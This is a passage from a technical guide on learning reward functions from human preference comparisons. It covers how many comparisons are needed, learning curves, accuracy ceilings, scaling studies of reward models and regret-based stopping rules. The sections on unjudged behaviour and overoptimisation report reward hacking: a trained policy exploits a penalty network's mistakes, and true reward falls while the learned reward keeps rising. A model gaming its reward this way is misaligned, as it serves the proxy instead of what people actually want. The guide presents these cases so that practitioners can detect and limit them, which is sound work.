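The pooled answers look like those of someone who hardly cares which path the arm takes. The arm would take the low path, which lowers every hurried user's reward by 0.8. Collecting more answers from the same mixture of people would make the estimate of this compromise more precise but would not improve the compromise itself.

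No single reward fits the pooled answers exactly. The first row implies that the low path is better than the short one by 0.22, but adding the gaps from the other two rows gives 0.28. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in such cases, as answers accumulate, the fit approaches the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true answer frequencies, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. So a different selection of questions would produce a different reward, even with unlimited answers from the same people.

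When preferences differ greatly in strength, a pooled fit also works more like a vote than an average of people's rewards. Suppose 90% of users prefer a fast path by 0.5, and 10% prefer a slow path by 10 because hot coffee frightens them. About 56% of the answers favour the fast path, so the pooled reward does too, but the average of the users' rewards favours the slow path by 0.55.

The remedy is to learn a separate reward for each group, which takes more feedback. In the earlier example with ten features and weak preferences, 2,000 comparisons led to an error of 8.4°. A separate reward for a group that supplied only 200 of them would have an error of about 25°, so the group would gain from it only if its true weights were more than roughly 25° from the pooled ones. The cautious and hurried weights are 50° apart, so a small hurried group among cautious users would benefit. Building each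 person's reward from a few shared ones, as LoRe does, would require fewer answers.

### Behaviour that nobody has judged

People give feedback on behaviour they have seen, but a policy trained on the learned reward can behave in ways they haven't seen. Tien and colleagues measured the EPIC distance between learned and true rewards. For a large network, the distance was 0.21 on the states in the training comparisons. On the states the trained policy visited, it was 0.707, the same as for uncorrelated rewards, so the learned reward was almost useless there. A smaller network was slightly less accurate on the training states, with a distance of 0.23, but more accurate on the states its policy visited, with a distance of 0.60.

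A team can test for this by asking people to compare some of the trained policy's runs with older ones. At four seconds each, 100 comparisons take about seven minutes. If the learned reward predicted 95% of the answers about old runs but only 70% of the new ones, the drop would be too large to be chance.

Comparing more of the old runs can't fill the gap, so the usual remedy is to collect feedback on what the policy does now. People have to be available throughout training, and the team has to update both the reward and the policy after every round. This doesn't always work. In each round of a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues took ten runs from the newest policy, had a program compare them with each other and with the old runs, and continued training. After 50 rounds, the policy was still poor even though the accuracy was still high. Ten runs per round may have been too few, or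 the network may have kept learning new shortcuts.

They also tried penalising the policy for unfamiliar behaviour, which requires no extra feedback. They trained a second network to recognise such behaviour and used its score to reduce the reward. The results got worse, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the second network's mistakes as well.

### When a slightly wrong model is better

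Fixed errors aren't always worth removing, because with few signals, a simple model that is slightly wrong can beat a correct one that has more weights to learn. Suppose the true reward has ten features and a weight vector of length 1, but seven of the weights are only about 0.1 each. A model that leaves out those seven features can never get closer than 15° to the true weights. The earlier formula for random comparisons gives roughly these shares of misordered pairs.

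| Comparisons | Three features, slightly wrong | Ten features, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 19% |
| 500 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 8.4% | 2.1% |

The simple model is better up to nearly 500 comparisons, and after that it hardly improves. Neural network size involves a similar trade-off. In experiments by Tien and colleagues, larger networks led to worse policies with 780 comparisons, but with 52,326 comparisons, performance on the feeding task improved steadily with network size.

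The argument holds only for features that matter little in every situation the robot will meet. If few of the compared paths cross a laptop, leaving out the laptop feature might barely change the average error, but the learned reward would not penalize the arm for crossing one. A project with 100 comparisons can safely ignore a slight preference about height, but it should keep any feature that could cause serious damage if left out.

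## Measure the learning curve and decide when to stop

The error rates in the last example came from a formula that requires the true weights. A team working with real people can instead measure a learning curve, which shows how the error falls as the number of signals grows, and use it to decide whether to pay for another batch of answers.

### From answers to a curve

1. Set aside a random sample of comparisons before any training. If several comparisons concern the same prompt or the same pair of paths, keep them all on one side of the split.
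2. Train on subsets of the remaining comparisons, each twice as large as the one before, such as 125, 250, 500 and 1,000. Repeat each size with several random subsets and average the results.
3. Measure each learned reward's error on the comparisons set aside in step 1.
4. Plot the error against the number of comparisons, with logarithmic scales on both axes.
5. Fit the curve E(n) = a × n^(−b) + c, where c is the error that remains however many signals the team collects.
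6. Resample the answers at random many times, refit the curve each time, and report the range that contains the middle 90% of the predictions.

If c is zero, taking logarithms gives log E = log a − b × log n, which is a straight line on these axes. Doubling the data then always multiplies the error by 2^(−b). With b = 0.5, going from 100 to 200 comparisons removes 29% of the error, and so does going from 10,000 to 20,000. With b = 0.1, each doubling removes only 7%. Asghari and colleagues recommend a logarithmic scale for the number of labels because an ordinary scale hides such differences between methods.

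A positive c flattens the line, but the first few points may not show it. In the earlier example, the error was 2/√n + 0.1, which is 0.3 after 100 signals and 0.2 after 400. A straight line through these two points predicts an error of 0.02 after a million signals, but the actual error is 0.102.

Three points are enough to calculate c if the number of signals grows by the same factor each time:

c = (E₁E₃ − E₂²)/(E₁ + E₃ − 2E₂)

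After 1,600 signals the error is 0.15, and the formula correctly gives c = 0.1. But if the team measures that error as 0.14 or 0.16, the formula gives c = 0.05 or 0.13.

Real curves are just as sensitive. The small-network experiment by Pukdee and colleagues also included simulated answers that no Bradley-Terry model could fit. The table shows the average error in the predicted choice probabilities, in percentage points.

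| Comparisons | Answers follow the model | Answers don't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 2,048 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 8,192 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 32,768 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

The formula, applied to the last three rows, gives a remaining error of 5.5 points for the second column, where some error is permanent, and 2.7 points for the first column, where the error should in theory eventually vanish. Each figure in the first column has a standard error of up to 0.8 points, which is enough to make the error appear to level off above zero. One flat stretch is therefore not a good enough reason to stop collecting data.

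### The accuracy ceiling

With real people, the usual measure in step 3 is the share of answers that the learned reward predicts. In the earlier case with ten features and weights of length 1, even the true reward would predict only 67.5% of the answers. The table shows the same calculation for learned rewards.

| Comparisons used for training | Pairs in the wrong order | Answers predicted correctly |
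|---|---|---|
| 125 | 17% | 64.9% |
| 250 | 13% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 9% | 66.7% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 67.1% |
| 2,000 | 4.7% | 67.3% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 67.5% |

An accuracy of 66% is only 1.5 points below the maximum, even though it looks poor. Accuracy also changes too little here to show when to stop. Between 250 and 2,000 comparisons, it rises by only 1.3 points, while the share of misordered pairs falls by almost two-thirds. Measuring accuracy with a standard error of 2 points takes about 550 held-out answers, and even then chance could hide the whole improvement.

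Testing both rewards on the same answers makes the comparison more precise, because only the pairs they disagree about can affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree about 10% of pairs, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points with 550 answers, compared with 2.8 points when each reward has its own test set.

The team can run a more sensitive check without collecting extra answers. They split the training data in half, learn a reward from each half, and count how often the two rewards disagree on a large set of pairs that nobody has judged. Two rewards that are each learned from 500 comparisons would disagree on about 13% of pairs. Dividing by √2 gives 9%, the share that each reward gets wrong. This works only for random errors. If the model lacks a feature, both rewards lack it, so they can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

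To find that kind of error, the team has to know how far the accuracy is from its ceiling, which it can estimate by asking some questions twice. A person who picks the better option with probability p gives the same answer both times with probability p² + (1 − p)². In the ten-feature case, this averages 58.6%. If all the questions were equally hard, an agreement rate A would imply a ceiling of

(1 + √(2A − 1))/2

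which is 70.7% here. The real ceiling is lower because some questions are harder than others, so the formula gives an upper limit. If the reward gaps are normally distributed and her answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, an agreement rate of 58.6% corresponds to the correct ceiling of 67.5%.

The repeats should come long after the first answers, with the two options swapped on the screen. If the annotator remembers her first answer, she will seem more consistent than she is, and the estimated ceiling will be too high. If one reward has to serve several people, someone else should answer the repeated question, because disagreements between people also lower the ceiling. The estimate is rough. With 200 repeats, the agreement rate has a standard error of 3.5 points, which puts the ceiling anywhere from 66% to 75%.

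### Learning curves for language models

The ten-feature curve falls smoothly from the start, but the curve for a large network may begin with a flat stretch. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a six-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores determined the preferred response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that point, all improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. A method that does little better than chance in a pilot with 500 comparisons might therefore still work with more data.

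For human comparisons, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a rough fit for the accuracy of reward models trained on judgements of helpfulness:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 × log(D/80,000)

P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the number of comparisons adds one percentage point of accuracy, and doubling the model's size adds half a point. At that rate, going from 72% to 75% would take eight times as many comparisons. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since it would eventually predict an accuracy above 100%. The fit also applies only to the helpfulness data. On another set of comparisons, the results changed abruptly between smaller and larger models, which made simple predictions difficult.

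In the largest of these studies, *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes instead of hired labellers. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured the loss on 12 test sets. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled choice.

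On tests with deliberately flawed responses, the loss fell as a power of the number of training pairs. On tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics, larger models improved on more of the tests than smaller ones did. On subjective preferences, the loss showed no downward trend. The researchers attribute this partly to style, because with more training the models' scores depended less on features such as length, which some of the subjective tests rewarded. A flat curve can therefore mean that the training and test data reflect different preferences, in which case collecting more votes won't help.

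Extrapolation can also underestimate the improvement from more data. The training loss of the largest WorldPM model dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. A curve fitted to the first 10 million pairs would not have predicted the drop.

The newest of these studies, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), measures the true reward of the responses a reward model selects, instead of the model's accuracy. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then used each trained model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The highest true reward they could reach this way fitted a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For their smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and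 80.3% for √M. The pattern persisted when random errors changed 33.6% of the labels.

This growth is so slow that, if the curve continued, repeating the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. They explain this with a simplified model in which the rewards of different responses are independent. M comparisons then give information about at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M random draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average.

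A reward with ten features behaves differently, because every comparison provides information about all responses. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of labels, because the researchers added labels by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset therefore had 600 comparisons on only two prompts, and a project that spread 600 comparisons over 600 prompts might do much better. The researchers also didn't test the falling power plus a constant, so their fit is no reason to abandon that formula.

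Prompts also mattered in *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), which trained reward models on a mixture of preference comparisons and reasoning answers marked right or wrong. More training data made the reward models better at picking the best of several responses, and new prompts helped more than extra responses to the same prompts. But when the researchers trained a language model on the learned reward, its performance rose early and then barely improved, even though the learned reward kept increasing. With a nine-billion-parameter reward model, the average score on five benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 52.3.

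In this work, the reward models improved with more data, and the plateau came in policy training. Asghari and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite it as evidence that more preference data brings insignificant gains. Adding data during policy training can even do harm. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered performance, apparently because good prompts were scarce.

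### Too much optimisation

The number of comparisons also limits how hard a policy can safely optimise the learned reward. The standard measure of optimisation is the KL divergence from the original policy. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to give a response than the original was, averaged over the new policy's responses. Picking the best of N responses gives a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 when N is 1,000.

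Gao and colleagues found that the true reward first rises with optimisation and then falls, even while the learned reward keeps rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, their fits for the gain in true reward are

best of N: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best of about 1,400 responses has a gain of 1.25. Choosing among 570,000 responses reduces the gain to 1.05, because the extra candidates include more that the reward model overrates.

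The researchers chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced the overoptimisation, but α and β didn't change with the amount of data in a simple way. Aouad and colleagues' theory implies that the permitted KL divergence should grow with log M. For best-of-N, ten times as many comparisons would then justify choosing among about ten times as many responses.

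This is a guide to how the limit grows, not to its value. In both studies, the researchers could find the peak because they had the true reward. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method doesn't suit the other.

### Stopping rules

With a Bayesian method, the team can use the posterior to decide when to stop. The simplest rule is to draw many weight vectors from the posterior and stop when, say, 95% of them are within 10° of the estimate. In the ten-feature case this takes about 2,600 comparisons, nearly twice the 1,400 needed to bring the typical error down to 10°. If the score for choosing questions subtracts a penalty for asking, the team can also stop when no remaining question scores above zero.

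Using width to decide when to stop can waste feedback, because some uncertainty has no effect on behaviour. In the cup example, weights that were 72° off still led the arm to the best path. A bound on regret avoids this problem. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) calculates one from demonstrations.

1. Draw many reward functions from the posterior.
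2. For each one, calculate how much worse the robot's policy is than the best policy for that reward.
3. Sort these losses and take a high percentile, such as the 95th. This is the value at risk.
4. Move slightly further up the list to allow for the limited number of draws. With 1,000 draws, the 95% confidence bound is the 961st loss instead of the 950th.

Suppose the cup arm plans to take the low path. Its regret is 0 if the person has the cautious weights and 0.8 if she has the hurried ones. While the probability of the cautious weights is 90%, the 95th percentile of regret is 0.8, so the arm should ask for more feedback. Once that probability reaches 96%, the 95th percentile drops to 0 and the arm can stop. But the rule doesn't account for how bad the remaining 4% of cases could be. If they included a burn, the team should use a stricter percentile or the average of the worst losses.

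Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random simulated grids, using error-free demonstrations of 100 steps each. The 95th-percentile bound was at least as high as the true regret in 98% of trials, and the 99th-percentile bound in all of them. The 95th-percentile bound fell from 0.94 after one demonstration to 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. A bound based on Syed and Schapire's formula would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. But the new bound depends on how careful the demonstrator is assumed to be. When 20% of the actions were random but the method assumed near-perfect behaviour, the bound was often too low, so a robot using it would have stopped too early.

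*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) turns the bound into a stopping rule. It divides regret by the gap between the best policy and a random one, so a person can set a limit of, for example, 10% or 30%. The robot stops when its 95th-percentile bound is below that limit. The paper compares this rule with two simpler ones. One stops when the policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy matches every demonstration in a held-out set.

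A rule's F1 score is 1 if it never stops too early and never misses a point at which it could have stopped. In simulated grid and driving tasks, the regret rule scored close to 1 at every threshold from 10% to 50%. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule, whose accuracy was not significantly different. The rule that stops when the policy is unchanged used slightly fewer demonstrations in these tasks but was much less accurate, since several demonstrations in a row may contain the same information. The regret rule also tolerated some bad demonstrations, keeping false stops below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

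Eleven people then taught simulated robots the same two kinds of task, with a threshold of 30%. The regret rule stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the states in the grid and 25% in the driving task, while the other rules needed 45% to 69%, and these savings were statistically significant. People rated the behaviour learned with the regret rule 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.0 to 4.0 for the other rules, but the differences in ratings were not statistically significant.

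These rules all assume that the model behind the posterior is correct. If the list of features omits the laptop, the posterior can become very narrow around reward functions that don't account for laptops, and the regret bound will be close to zero.

### Let people judge the behaviour

The most important check is therefore to train a policy on the learned reward and have people judge what it does. Anyone watching the spinning robot arm in the experiments by Tien and colleagues would have seen at once that the learned reward was wrong, even though its accuracy was high.

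The team can show people runs of the new policy next to runs of a reference, such as a good demonstration or the current system, without revealing which is which. With 200 judgements, the share that favours the new policy has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If people really prefer the new policy 60% of the time, a test of this size will detect the preference about four times in five.

The team can't measure a language model's true reward, so people should judge versions saved at several points during training to find the peak. Judging three versions against the original model would take 600 answers. The team can then keep the version people like best, even if a later one has a higher learned reward.

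Rare accidents need a separate test. If the arm spills nothing in 200 independent runs, the team can only be 95% confident that it spills the cup less than about 1.5% of the time. To establish a lower limit, the team needs more runs or runs set up to include the dangerous situations.

### A complete budget for ten features

Suppose a team wants a ten-feature reward function that ranks at most 5% of random pairs in the wrong order, and each answer takes four seconds.

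| Step | New answers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: 300 questions, 200 of them asked twice | 500 | 33 minutes |
| Estimate | 0 | none |
| Main collection | 1,500 | 100 minutes |
| Test on held-out questions | 550 | 37 minutes |
| Judging the trained policy | 200 | 13 minutes |
| Total | 2,750 | about 3 hours |

The pilot shows how strong the person's preferences are. With 300 comparisons, the estimated length of the weight vector has a standard error of about 0.15. If the estimate is 1, the formula for random comparisons gives 1,700 as the number of answers needed. But the true length could plausibly be between 0.7 and 1.3, so the number needed could be between 1,100 and 3,200. The 200 repeats give the first estimate of the accuracy ceiling.

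The team then collects 1,500 more comparisons in three rounds and updates the estimate after each round. With the first answers from the pilot, this makes 1,800 training comparisons, which should leave 4.9% of pairs in the wrong order. If the preferences turn out weaker than the pilot suggested, the team collects more comparisons before it uses the held-out questions.

The learned reward should predict about 67% of the answers to those questions, and a result between 63% and 71% is consistent with that. The last step is to train the policy and have people compare it with the reference. The team can then decide as follows.

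| Held-out accuracy | Learning curve | People's judgement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the ceiling | Within the target | Good | Stop |
| Near the ceiling | Still above the target | Good | Collect more only if the remaining errors matter |
| Well below the ceiling | Still falling | Any | Collect another batch |
| Well below the ceiling | Flat | Any | Look for a missing feature or a wrong model of the person |
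| Near the ceiling | Any | Poor | Check the policy's training, optimise less, and collect comparisons of the new behaviour |

If the result is good, there is little reason to continue. The next 100 answers would take about seven minutes and reduce the share of misordered pairs by only 0.13 percentage points. Doubling the training data would take another two hours and reduce that share from 4.9% to 3.5%.
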